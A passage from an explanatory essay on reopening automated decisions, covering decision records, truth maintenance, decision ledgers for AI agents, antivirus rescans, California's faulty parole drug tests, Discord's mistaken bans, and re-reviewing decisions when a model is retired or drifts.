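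EU law already allows limits of this kind. A platform may refuse to deal with an outside dispute body if the same issue about the same content has already been resolved. It must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Before doing so, it must warn them and consider the number and share of their complaints that are unfounded, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, their intention. The ICO lets organisations take longer to answer someone who makes several requests. These measures target people who misuse the system, whereas a ban on any further review after one refusal restricts Hanson as much as someone who has filed a hundred baseless complaints.

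Scheduled re-reviews would also reduce repeat appeals. A seller who knows the marketplace will review the suspension in six months, under the rules then in force, has less reason to send the same complaint every month.

### Review before deletion

A successful appeal against a suspension restores access only to the photos, messages and other data that the company has not deleted in the meantime. Google said that it was not deleting any data in Dunnagan's case, but TechSpot reports that other users complained of missing files and emails after they regained their accounts.

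A company should review a suspension before deleting anything it can't restore, whatever the normal schedule and whether or not the owner has complained. The interval formula does not give the right date for this review, because it is based on harm that builds up day by day, whereas deletion does most of its harm at once. The review should check whether the suspension was right at first and whether it still is.

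Suppose that 3% of suspensions are wrong or out of date when deletion is due, that losing the data would cost the owner $5,000, and that a review catches 70% of these cases. Each review then prevents an average loss of $105, well above its $40 cost. A full review is not worthwhile for an empty account that a bot created last week, because the possible loss is close to zero. A company with millions of such accounts can delete them after an automatic check and have its staff review accounts that somebody has used for years.

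The review also has to finish before the deletion date, and a year may not be long enough. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can wait until the end of the sixth month to complain. If the platform takes a month to answer and the outside body takes the full 180 days, the decision comes after about 13 months. The platform should postpone deletion while a complaint or dispute is open, and leave the user time to take the next step after a refusal. It should also send the warning somewhere other than the locked account, since a user can't read messages in a disabled mailbox.

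Companies can't keep everything forever, because storage costs money, the GDPR limits how long they may keep personal data, and some of the material may be illegal. But keeping data a few months longer usually does far less harm than deleting it by mistake. Companies can also offer the owner a copy of any lawful data before deleting it, which prevents much of the harm even if the review is wrong.

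The same rule applies to the quarantined laptop. Disconnecting it is easy to reverse, but wiping it destroys the employee's files and possibly the evidence of how the attacker got in. A technician should confirm the infection and save a copy of the disk before anyone wipes it. Likewise, the marketplace should review the seller's suspension before it gives the shop's name to somebody else or erases years of customer ratings.

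## Recording a decision's reasons so that new facts reopen it

An appeal brings new facts to a decision only if the person affected knows about them and submits them. Often the organisation already has the fact it needs. For example, a project report records that the contractor's migration has ended, or the marketplace relaxes its rule on used cosmetics. But whoever reads the report may not know that the contractor can still open the customer database, and the staff who relax the rule may not know which sellers lost their accounts under the old one. People can connect a new fact with an old decision only if someone wrote down what the decision depended on.

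### What the record should contain

A record of the contractor's access might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Contract ending 30 June; project plan, version 3 | To judge whether the decision was right when made |
| Last verified | Contract on 5 January; plan on 8 January | To know how long ago anyone checked each fact |
| Reasons | The contractor is copying customer records to the new system | To test whether the reasons still hold |
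| Model version and approver | Access agent 2.3 recommended approval; the manager gave it | To find the decision again if the model proves faulty |
| Deadline for changing course | 1 February, when the contractor receives a full copy of the records | To review while a change can still prevent the harm |
| Watch conditions | "The migration is complete"; "the contractor moves to another project" | To recognise news that should reopen the decision |

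*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends a similar list for the claims that an AI agent remembers: the source, object, version and reason, plus any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also includes any dissent. This is useful because an objection raised when the decision is made often describes what could go wrong later. If a colleague warned that the contractor would need the records for only a few weeks, that warning should become a watch condition.

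A record needs a "last verified" date as well as a link to its evidence. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link between a stored belief and its source stays correct even after a newer record replaces the source. If the company issues a fourth version of the project plan that ends the migration in March, the contractor's record still links correctly to version 3. The date shows the reviewer that nobody has looked for a newer plan since 8 January.

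Age alone is a poor guide to whether evidence still holds. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that, after the same delay, verdicts on proposed actions changed at rates from 5.3% to 48.4% across five environments for self-adjusting software. A signed contract with a fixed end date may need no check for months, while a project plan can change every week, so each piece of evidence needs its own date.

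Reasons are most useful when recorded as conditions that software can test. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may refund up to £100, proposes an £80 refund for a defective product and waits for approval. If the customer's name changes in the meantime, the software updates the name and keeps the refund. If the limit falls to £90, the refund still stands, but a limit of £50 blocks it, as does a refund that another worker has already issued. If somebody corrects the order to show that the product had no defect, the agent must reconsider the refund.

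A change in the evidence is therefore a reason to check a decision, but not necessarily to reverse it. Lyu and colleagues compared their system, ATR, with one that discarded the agent's plan after every change. The simpler system discarded all 84,000 plans that the change had not affected, while ATR kept them and still stopped all 126,000 invalid ones. But these runs repeated only 15 different cases, and developers wrote the conditions by hand. The test shows that software can correctly apply a complete set of conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one.

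### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reason fails

Storing reasons so that a program can withdraw its conclusions is an old idea in AI. Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT and published it in 1979. The system stored a justification for each belief, listing what the belief depended on. When a justification failed, the system withdrew the belief unless another justification supported it, then checked whatever depended on that belief. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, argues that the seminal idea was a separate module that maintains beliefs for the rest of the program, rather than any particular mechanism.

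The contractor's access depends on the beliefs that the contractor works for the company, has passed the background check and needs the customer records. The last belief depends on the migration being unfinished. When the project manager marks the migration as complete in month four, the system withdraws that belief and then the access. It also withdraws anything that depended on the access, such as a firewall exception for the contractor's home computer.

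Suppose the manager had also recorded that the contractor will answer users' questions about the new system until June and needs the records to do so. The access would then have a second justification and should continue after the migration ends. Losing the justification for a conclusion doesn't prove the conclusion false. If the background check expires, the company no longer knows whether the contractor would pass, so it needs a new check.

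Language models often drop a conclusion when one of its reasons is withdrawn, even if another reason still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models gave the right answer 93.1% of the time when a different candidate should now win, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and should still have won.

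Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%, but telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped only a little. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, ordinary software can track which justifications remain, so it is safer to let it identify the decisions that have lost their support and to use a language model for the harder job of reading the news.

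McAllester explains that a basic version of truth maintenance takes time roughly proportional to the number of stored relationships, while a later version works out in advance what follows from every possible set of premises, which can take exponential time and memory. The basic version is enough for decision records, because the company only has to know what follows from the facts that have just changed.

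### Decisions that depend on other decisions

New facts often affect a decision through several intermediate steps. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that publish software and remember which items have passed verification. A library may pass because it uses a model that passed, and the model may pass because it carries a valid signing key. If somebody revokes the key, the security notice names only the key. An agent later asked to publish the library finds its own record that the library passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, and sees no connection with the notice.

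In long simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. A system called Tether also recorded what each verdict depended on and marked a verdict as unsettled when any part of its support failed. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of those items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Marking every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the agent saw its whole memory at once without these dependencies recorded, it still published 25% of the failing items.

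PACMI, a similar system by some of the same researchers, distinguishes several ways a memory can go out of date. In an example from *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. PACMI marks the old address as superseded. It then follows the recorded links to claims that the old address supported, such as which restaurants are nearby, and marks those claims as needing verification. Plans that used those claims become historical records. Everything else stays active, including memories that merely resemble the outdated ones. PACMI deletes nothing, so it can still answer where the user used to live.

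In a test of 100 cases with three questions each, PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best of five other memory systems. Most of this advantage came from a separate check for questions that wrongly assumed an outdated fact. Without that check, accuracy fell to 83%. Preventing PACMI from following links raised its errors only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

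The links probably mattered less than in the Tether study because each case contained only six old memories. The model that wrote the answers saw up to five items at a time, and these nearly always included the new evidence directly. A company with 10,000 permissions is more like Tether's long histories, where the notice and the request were often far apart. The people who built the test also gave PACMI its links, so the results don't show whether a system can find links by itself.

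When a fact changes, the record should keep both the old and new statements with their dates. A system that used a language model to rewrite outdated memories correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past. If a manager replaces "the migration runs until June" with "the migration ended in April", nobody can later tell whether the contractor's access was justified in March.

### A ledger of open decisions

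PACMI and Tether trace the effects of a change after it enters an agent's memory. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, ask how outside news can reach the decisions it affects. In their main example, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 to choose a restaurant for 20:30, and it picks the best-rated one within walking distance. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency repairs, starting at 19:50, at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The notice mentions neither the restaurant nor the district, but it means the user should eat somewhere else.

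Merimi and colleagues give every decision six timestamps:

- when somebody wrote the evidence
- when somebody last verified it
- when the model decided
- the last moment at which the decision can change
- when the user acts on it
- when the outcome becomes known

In the example, the assistant can change the restaurant until 19:00, so it has 20 minutes to connect the notice with the booking.

A fact can change between the time it is verified and the time the user acts on it. If it changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is e^(−λt), where t is the time since the last verification. Checking the evidence just before deciding shortens t, but the fact can still change between the decision and the action, and only news that arrives after the decision can reduce that risk.

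At the earlier rate of 0.001 per day, a fact that the manager verified on the day of the decision has about a 94% chance of still holding 60 days later. If the evidence was already 30 days old, the chance is 91%. If a decision depends on three such facts that change independently, the chance that all three still hold after 60 days is only 84%, even if the manager verified them all on the day of the decision.

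Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger to deal with the remaining risk. When the model decides, it writes an entry with its choice, the alternatives, the evidence and the relevant times. The entry also stores background facts, such as the substation that supplies the district and other names for the district. A program then compares each new notice with the open decisions and sends it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads the entry and any notices that have arrived, and keeps or changes its choice. If none have arrived, the choice stands and the model doesn't have to run again.

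The program can match notices against the text of the decision, all the background facts, or watch conditions. The model writes the watch conditions by describing three to eight events that would spoil the plan. It names everything the plan depends on and leaves out what the user doesn't need. For the restaurant, it should mention a power cut at the substation but not a tram strike, because the user will walk.

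A standing decision can be acted on at any time. The contractor can open the database on any day, so the company shouldn't hold notices until a deadline. It should review the access soon after a match, and immediately if the notice reports a dismissal. The deadline in the record matters when an effect is about to become irreversible, such as when a platform is about to delete a suspended user's data.

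### The accuracy formula

Merimi and colleagues calculate the accuracy A of the final decisions as

A = (1 − p)K + p[qS + (1 − q)L].

p is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. The first term therefore represents the decisions that the model rightly keeps. Among the decisions that should change, q is the share that receive the decisive news. S is the chance that the model changes such a decision given that news, and L is the chance that it does so without the news, perhaps because of an unrelated notice.

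Take 1,000 access permissions, of which 200 should end, so p is 0.2. Suppose the model gets the news about 180 of those 200 (90%) and ends 95% of them, or 171. It also ends 5% of the 20 it gets no news about, or 1, and keeps 97% of the 800 that should continue, or 776. It is then right about 948 permissions, an accuracy of 94.8%. With no news at all, it would keep everything and be right about 800, or 80%.

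Now suppose the company sends the model every notice. The model receives all the decisive news, so it ends 190 of the 200 permissions that should end. But the extra notices also cause errors, and it now keeps only 85% (680) of the permissions that should continue. Overall accuracy falls to 87%.

The formula can mislead because it counts every mistake equally. At the earlier costs of $3,000 for access wrongly left open and $300 for access wrongly removed, mistakes cost $91,200 with selective delivery and $66,000 with every notice, so sending every notice is better despite being less accurate. For quarantined laptops, sending every notice would be much worse, because the model would mistakenly release 96 more machines at $50,000 each. An organisation should multiply the number of each kind of error by its cost before choosing how widely to send news.

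### What happened when the news arrived

Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on artificial decisions about dinners, journeys, purchases and similar plans. In one test, 48 of 75 decisions should have changed. Without any later notices, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3-235B all scored 36%, because they were right only about the 27 decisions that should not have changed. A simple text search, which matched words in each notice with the decision and its evidence, raised their scores to 97.3%, 98.7% and 85.3%.

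A harder test included 128 decisions, half of which should have changed. Half of the notices that should have changed a decision either used another name for something the plan depended on or named something it depended on indirectly, such as the substation. The test also included 96 misleading matches, where a notice concerned something that the background facts mentioned but the user didn't need. The table shows the results for text search.

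| What the notices were matched with | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Decision text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
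| Every notice to every open decision | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Watch conditions brought in most of the decisive news and little misleading news. Claude did about as well with all the background facts as with watch conditions, but the two weaker models did best with watch conditions. Claude wrote the watch conditions for all three models, so a weak model that writes its own might do worse.

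The weaker models lost accuracy when they received every notice because they tended to treat any news about a plan as a reason to abandon it, so each extra notice gave them another chance to make this mistake. In another comparison, where the models received only related notices, Claude kept all 64 decisions that should have stood, while Qwen kept 41% and Ministral 19%. Both weaker models abandoned all 16 plans for which the disruption would end before the activity began.

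Software can do some of this checking. In the 75-decision test, a rule that discarded notices about changes starting after the activity had ended raised Qwen's score from 85.3% to 92.0%. The rule corrected six decisions and made one correct decision wrong, which is too few changes to be sure of the benefit. Still, comparing two dates is a job for ordinary software, so a decision record should store dates in separate fields that a program can read.

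The percentages don't predict how well a ledger would work in a real company, because the researchers invented every restaurant, railway and notice so they would know the right answers. In the harder test, they put the facts that linked each notice to its decision into the background list. Real notices are longer and vaguer, and the linking fact may be missing. At most three days passed between decision and action in the tests, while the contractor's access lasts for months.

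The ledger also accepts notices without checking that they are true. Someone who wants to keep access could falsely report that a project has been extended, and an attacker could report that an infected laptop is clean. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking users to confirm important changes. A notice can safely start a re-review, but it shouldn't lift a restriction by itself unless the company trusts whoever sent it.

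### Rescanning files in quarantine

Antivirus software already reopens many of its own decisions. It recognises malicious files using definitions, which its maker updates as new threats and mistakes are discovered. Ivanti's *Restoring a File from Quarantine* explains that the company's software receives new definitions at least once a day and then rescans quarantined files, so nobody has to appeal or remember that a file is there. The software restores a file if it can now clean it. It also restores a file if the new definitions show that it was harmless, according to Ivanti's *Manually Restore or Delete Files from Quarantine*.

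Kaspersky makes this rescan optional in Endpoint Security 10 and recommends scanning quarantined files regularly. A company that leaves the setting off and doesn't scan the files itself may keep harmless ones quarantined long after the definitions have improved.

In effect, every quarantined file has the same watch condition, "the definitions have changed". Scanning a file costs almost nothing, so the software can check them all after each update without working out which ones the update affects. A company can't do this with permissions at $40 a review, so it needs records and watch conditions to choose which permissions to review.

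A correct rescan may still not undo the decision. Ivanti's software doesn't automatically restore a file if another file with the same name has taken its place, or if the original came from a USB stick. A marketplace may find that it has given a suspended seller's shop name to someone else. Before staff restore a file by hand, Ivanti advises them to check whether other computers have quarantined the same file and to leave it in quarantine for at least two updates, which gives the next review new evidence.

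New virus definitions can also overturn a decision to let a file through. Hitachi Vantara's *Forcing files to be rescanned* recommends rescanning all files when new viruses appear, including files that haven't changed since their last scan. Hitachi Vantara's storage system can mark every file as unscanned and then check each one when somebody next opens it. This spreads out the work, although some files take longer to open the first time. After a major change, a company could similarly require a new check of permissions at the next login, before any further access. Nobody would then spend time checking permissions that people no longer use.

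The quarantined laptop needs more care than a single file. Suppose the new definitions show that the file the employee opened was harmless. If that file was the only reason for the quarantine, the decision was wrong from the start. But if the record shows that the laptop also contacted a server controlled by attackers, the quarantine is still justified and should continue. Without the record, a technician might release the laptop because the best-known reason no longer holds. Even when no other reason remains, a mistaken release is so harmful that the rescan should flag the laptop for a technician instead of reconnecting it automatically.

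### What triggers miss

A trigger can work only if the record includes the assumption that failed. Lyu and colleagues randomly left out the one link that would have stopped an invalid action. When they omitted it 1%, 5% or 10% of the time, about the same percentage of invalid actions went ahead. The Tether study found a similar problem when the agent verified an item and users explained its dependencies two conversations later. The agent then published 22% of the failing items instead of 0.6%, and nearly all the mistakes involved missing links.

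People tend to leave out assumptions that seem obvious. The manager who approves the contractor's access probably won't write that privacy law allows contractors to see customer records, or that the contractor's own computer is secure. Linking a decision to every fact the model was given would catch more of these assumptions, but it would cause more unnecessary reviews. It would still miss any assumption that wasn't in the evidence.

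Many changes also happen without an announcement. The contractor may finish the last useful piece of work without telling anyone, or a suspended seller may find an honest supplier. Lyu and colleagues treat change notices only as an early warning, and their system rechecks the conditions immediately before it acts. A company can similarly check at every login whether the contractor still has a valid contract. But no database shows whether the contractor still needs the customer records, so somebody has to ask.

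A system may fail to record a change even when someone mentions it. In the Tether study, one of the weaker models did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned while asking for something else.

Broad watch conditions catch more changes but can overwhelm reviewers. If a company has 10,000 permissions, about 10 might go out of date each day. Reviewing 300 matches a day at half an hour each would take 150 staff hours. Narrower conditions might match only 30 permissions and still include 8 of the 10 outdated ones, which would cut the work to 15 hours but leave the other two until a scheduled review. Merimi and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With watch conditions, sending each notice to only one decision delivered 72% of the decisive news. Sending it to five delivered 97%, but with nearly twice as many misleading notices as sending it to three.

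Scheduled reviews therefore remain necessary, but good triggers allow longer gaps between them. If triggers promptly catch a share q of the decisions that go out of date, the rate in the interval formula falls from r to r(1 − q), and the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − q). For the customer database, triggers that catch 75% of outdated permissions would double the interval from 63 days to 126. In the artificial test, watch conditions delivered 92% of decisive news. Even if triggers caught that share of outdated permissions, the company should still review each permission about every 220 days.

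The company can estimate q from its own reviews. If triggers uncover 60 outdated permissions in a year and careful scheduled reviews find another 20, the triggers caught about 75% of them. For each of those 20, the reviewer can work out which event should have reopened the decision and add it to the watch conditions for similar permissions.

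## Reopening decisions when the model or test behind them fails or is retired

New facts usually affect a few decisions at a time, but a faulty test or model can undermine every decision that relied on it. The organisation then needs a batch re-review, in which it finds all of those decisions and makes them again. California's parole board had to do this after thousands of suspect drug tests entered prisoners' files.

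### California's faulty drug tests

People in California prisons who take medication for addiction give urine samples at least every 90 days so that doctors can monitor their treatment. In spring 2024, the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics ran short of the chemical it normally used to screen for opiates and switched to another. *Faulty drug tests impact thousands of residents* (Callahan, 2025), in the prison newspaper San Quentin News, reports that the substitute had passed quality checks. But between April and July, the share of positive results rose from about 6% to about 20%. Officials believe nearly 6,000 tests were falsely positive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After nearly 6,000 California prisoners falsely tested positive for opioids*. Prison staff may not use these tests to discipline anyone, but the parole board can read them.

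Finding the fault took longer than it should have. The number of positives per 200 samples rose from the usual 12 or so to 40, which is far too many to be chance, so anyone who tracked the rate each week could have reported the problem in April. Quest wrote to the affected prisoners in September, and the state acknowledged the false results the following January.

The board then had to set two date ranges, one for the suspect tests and one for the decisions that might have relied on them. The tests spanned about four months, but a result stays in the file after the laboratory has gone back to its usual chemical, and a panel may read it a year later. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *Executive Board Meeting* (2025) shows that in June 2025 the board was searching for decisions made since 29 March 2024.

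To trace the decisions, the board made its search deliberately wide, looking for anyone in the treatment programme who had received a parole denial, a paper review or a ruling on a petition for an earlier hearing. The lawyers' group UnCommon Law told the Los Angeles Times that the search found at least 459 hearings, 75 administrative denials and 56 petitions. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported in February 2026 that nearly 100 of the people who tested positive for opiates in those months had then failed to get parole.

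Finally, the board's lawyers asked whether the evidence other than the positive test was enough to support the denial. If it wasn't, they ordered a new hearing. By early 2026 roughly a dozen people had been granted one.

It made sense to set aside every positive result from those months, because the programme had not confirmed them with a second test and nobody could tell which were false. If actual drug use stayed the same, about 14 of every 20 positives were false.

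### Objections to the board's remedy

The board's question was narrow. A denial usually cites several reasons, and those that remain without the test may be enough to support it even if the panel would have granted parole after a clean test. Christine Morse, a lawyer who represents prisoners at these hearings, told CalMatters that a denial may appear to rest on five or six reasons when the false positive was decisive. It would be fairer to ask whether a clean test could plausibly have changed the outcome. Rehearing all of the nearly 100 cases would have added little more than 1% to the 7,882 hearings the board scheduled for 2025. The greater burden would have fallen on victims' families, many of whom would have had to go through another hearing.

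The false results also affected other evidence. Nicholas Kistler, a prisoner at San Quentin, told Callahan that a psychological assessment rated him high risk because he didn't accept responsibility for a false positive he hadn't known about. His next panel may read the same assessment. Another prisoner, Oscar Constancio, won parole but lost it during the board's checks, after what he was told was a positive test. At his hearing he admitted to things that weren't true, because he thought denying them would count against him. Setting the test aside leaves the assessment and the admission in the file, where they look like independent evidence. A batch re-review therefore has to trace each faulty input to everything it influenced, as a truth maintenance system does with a failed belief.

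The review also looked only at past decisions. Natasha Baker of UnCommon Law called the review the board's "only remedy" and asked what would happen to people with a false positive who hadn't yet had a hearing. The prison department did put letters about the faulty tests in prisoners' health records, so a later panel can at least find the warning. In July 2025, the prison health service also began confirming positive opiate tests with a second test, which should prevent similar errors.

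Any batch of reopened cases will leave out some people with a similar complaint. In September 2025 the board denied parole to Phil Stamps, citing six positive tests for methamphetamine. His doctor was convinced the cause was a laboratory mix-up or a false positive. A commissioner replied that the tests didn't match the period or the drug affected by the faulty chemical. That was correct, but it ruled out only that fault. The board still had to decide whether an unconfirmed test was good evidence when the doctor who ordered it didn't believe the result.

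### Discord's mistaken bans

The chat platform Discord had an easier batch of decisions to correct in 2026. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. After a match, it should pause the user's uploads until staff have reviewed the image, but a bug made it ban the account instead. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that the bug hit about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend. According to one user, any image of a square grid could cause a ban, including chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens.

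Discord said the same bug stopped its software from lifting the bans, so they stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", as GMX quotes the company. Discord explained the problem only after a week of complaints from users, according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database.

A daily comparison of the accounts staff had cleared with the accounts the software still banned would have found the fault in May, because any account on both lists is an error. A similar check is useful after every re-review. For example, once a manager has ended the contractor's access to the customer database, somebody should test whether the login still works.

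Discord could lift all the bans at once because staff had already judged the accounts. California's board couldn't release everyone in its batch, because the other evidence against some of them may have been strong. Discord says it has restored every account, but other users attached a note to its announcement disputing this.

### What developers do when they retire a model

A model's retirement is a good time to review the decisions made with it, because the date is known in advance and most customers can't run the model afterwards. Retirement is not evidence that those decisions were wrong, since developers usually retire a model to free computing capacity for newer ones.

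Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sorts models into four states. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no further updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027 and named Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement.

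Active models have an earliest possible retirement date, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. A model can stay active after that date. For example, the earliest date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, and it was still active in December.

OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shut down. It promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 got six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, and OpenAI gives no reason for this in its list of retirements. Software can look up each model's shutdown date, so a company could schedule a review automatically.

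Anthropic also preserves old models. It promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development, use and deployment, and records any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under these commitments, in January 2026. Paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, and developers can request access to it. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for publishing essays after its interview.

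These documents help customers move future requests to a new model, but none covers decisions a model has already made. A retirement interview wouldn't help with those decisions, because the model has no memory of the cases it handled for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't easily review them either, since they don't know which sellers lost their accounts after a model labeled a listing counterfeit, so the marketplace has to do it.

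The marketplace can still borrow several features for its own schedule. It can announce when it will review a suspension, give the seller a few weeks' notice to send new evidence, and name the person who will take over the case if the original reviewer leaves. It also has to keep that name up to date, as Anthropic does with the replacements it lists for retired models. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, as the replacement for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which it retired in October 2025.

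The marketplace has to add a list of the decisions each model made, which it can compile if its decision records include the model version. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which can help the marketplace find the programs that used an old model and the decisions those programs produced. The marketplace also needs a rule for choosing which of those decisions to review.

### Deciding old cases again with a successor

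Suppose a marketplace is about to retire a moderation model while 10,000 of the model's seller suspensions are still in force. The marketplace runs the successor on the same files, and the new model would suspend 9,600 of the sellers but not the other 400 (4%).

This figure doesn't show which model is right. The successor may have recognised genuine goods in 300 of the 400 cases, or missed 300 good fakes, or it may just be more lenient. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found a similarly large difference between two people who scored recordings from the same batches of interviews by an AI agent. One reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower, yet that reviewer reported fewer critical failures. The scores alone could not show whose standard was correct. Zhang and Esposito warn that each version of an AI judge is in effect another rater, so a new version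 can change the results even when nothing else does.

Part of the 4% may also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The marketplace can measure this variation by running the old model on the same files again before retiring it. If the old model reverses 3% of its own suspensions, a 4% disagreement with the successor is weak evidence that the two models differ much.

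The marketplace also has to choose which evidence and rules to give the successor. Rerunning cases with the original evidence and rules can identify suspensions that were wrong from the start, while using current evidence and rules also identifies those that are no longer justified. At 40 cents a case, the marketplace can afford to do both, which helps separate sellers who deserve compensation from those whose suspensions were right until recently.

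People then have to settle the disagreements, preferably with evidence that neither model had, such as a supplier's confirmation of an invoice. To compare the methods, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 suspensions are wrong, and that a human review costs $40 and is always correct. Suppose also that the successor is right in 300 of the 400 disagreements, and that a quarter of the 500 suspensions the old model was least sure about are wrong. Each method in the table costs $20,000.

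| Method | Wrong suspensions found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The successor decides every case again and people review the 400 disagreements | 300 | The 700 cases in which both models are wrong |
| People review 500 cases chosen at random | About 50 | Most of the errors, but it shows roughly how many there are |
| People review the 500 cases the old model was least sure about | 125 | Cases in which the old model was confident and wrong |

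Running the successor model on every case finds the most errors here, but it misses mistakes that both models make. Models trained on similar data may well misread the same photograph.

Reviewing a random sample corrects few decisions, but it lets the marketplace estimate how many are wrong. Finding 50 errors in 500 cases suggests that between about 750 and 1,300 of the 10,000 suspensions are wrong. The marketplace can then judge whether a larger review is worth the money.

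Reviewing only borderline cases works if the old model usually gave low confidence scores when it was wrong. This is risky to assume after a fault, because the fault may have produced mistakes with high confidence scores. If the model labelled a seller's genuine sandals as fake with 99% confidence, a review of borderline cases will miss that decision.

Combining methods works better than using any one alone. The marketplace can run the successor model on every case, then have people review the 400 cases where the models disagree and, for another $12,000, a random 300 of the 9,600 where they agree. The sample would contain about 22 wrongful suspensions, which suggests that around 700 of the 9,600 are wrong. Reviewing the remaining 9,300 would cost $372,000, or about $550 for each wrongful suspension found. A wrongly suspended seller loses $600 a month in the earlier example, so the full review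 is worthwhile if the marketplace counts the sellers' losses.

The marketplace also needs a default for the 400 disputed suspensions while people review them. Given the earlier estimates of seller and buyer losses, lifting a suspension is better than keeping it if it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. A quick review of 50 of the 400 would show whether the successor is right often enough. If it is right in three-quarters of them, the marketplace should lift all 400 suspensions at once and suspend the remaining fraudsters again as the reviews identify them. Disputed laptop quarantines should stay in force until a technician has checked each machine, because a mistaken release does so much more harm.

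Access permissions need this exercise even more than suspensions do, since nobody appeals against a permission that a faulty agent should have refused.

### Models that change between versions

The model version in a decision record doesn't fully identify the model, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026.

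The average raw score hardly changed, partly because a stricter reviewer joined in May. After correcting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The company logged three updates in that time, but these account for little of the movement. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the previous update. Somebody may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have changed the model without renaming it, or the agent may have been interviewing different kinds of applicants.

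Zhang and Esposito then calculated how long an evaluation stays useful. Let P be the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, which measures how uncertain it is, and let q be the variance that unexplained changes add each week. After s weeks the total is P + qs. The uncertainty is as large as a change of size D when

s = (D² − P)/q.

The largest change around any of the company's updates was 0.20 standard deviations. Unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so q is the square of that, about 0.0074, and P was about 0.003. With these values, after five weeks without an evaluation the company could miss a change as large as the largest one seen around an update.

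The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks. Quality also changed in a few jumps rather than steadily, so the next jump could come before five weeks have passed, even the day after an evaluation. Other agents will change at different rates, so each company has to estimate the rate for its own agents.

Regular evaluations also limit the size of a batch re-review. If a test shows that a moderation model has worsened, every suspension since the last good test is suspect. If the model suspends 10,000 accounts a month, the marketplace has about 5,000 to review when it tests every two weeks, but 30,000 when it tests once a quarter. More frequent tests cost more. Zhang and Esposito derive a square-root rule for the best interval between tests, which is close to the rule for reviewing decisions.

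One test is to run the model every week on the same 300 old cases, for which people have already established the correct answers. At 40 cents a case, this costs $120 a week. Because the cases and answers stay the same, a lasting fall in the score points to a change in the model or its settings. The test would not detect a new type of fraud absent from the old cases, so the marketplace still needs people to check a sample of recent suspensions.

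### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks use models to decide who gets credit and which payments look fraudulent. In 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, on managing such models. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance, SR 26-2. It has replaced SR 11-7, according to a Federal Reserve letter.

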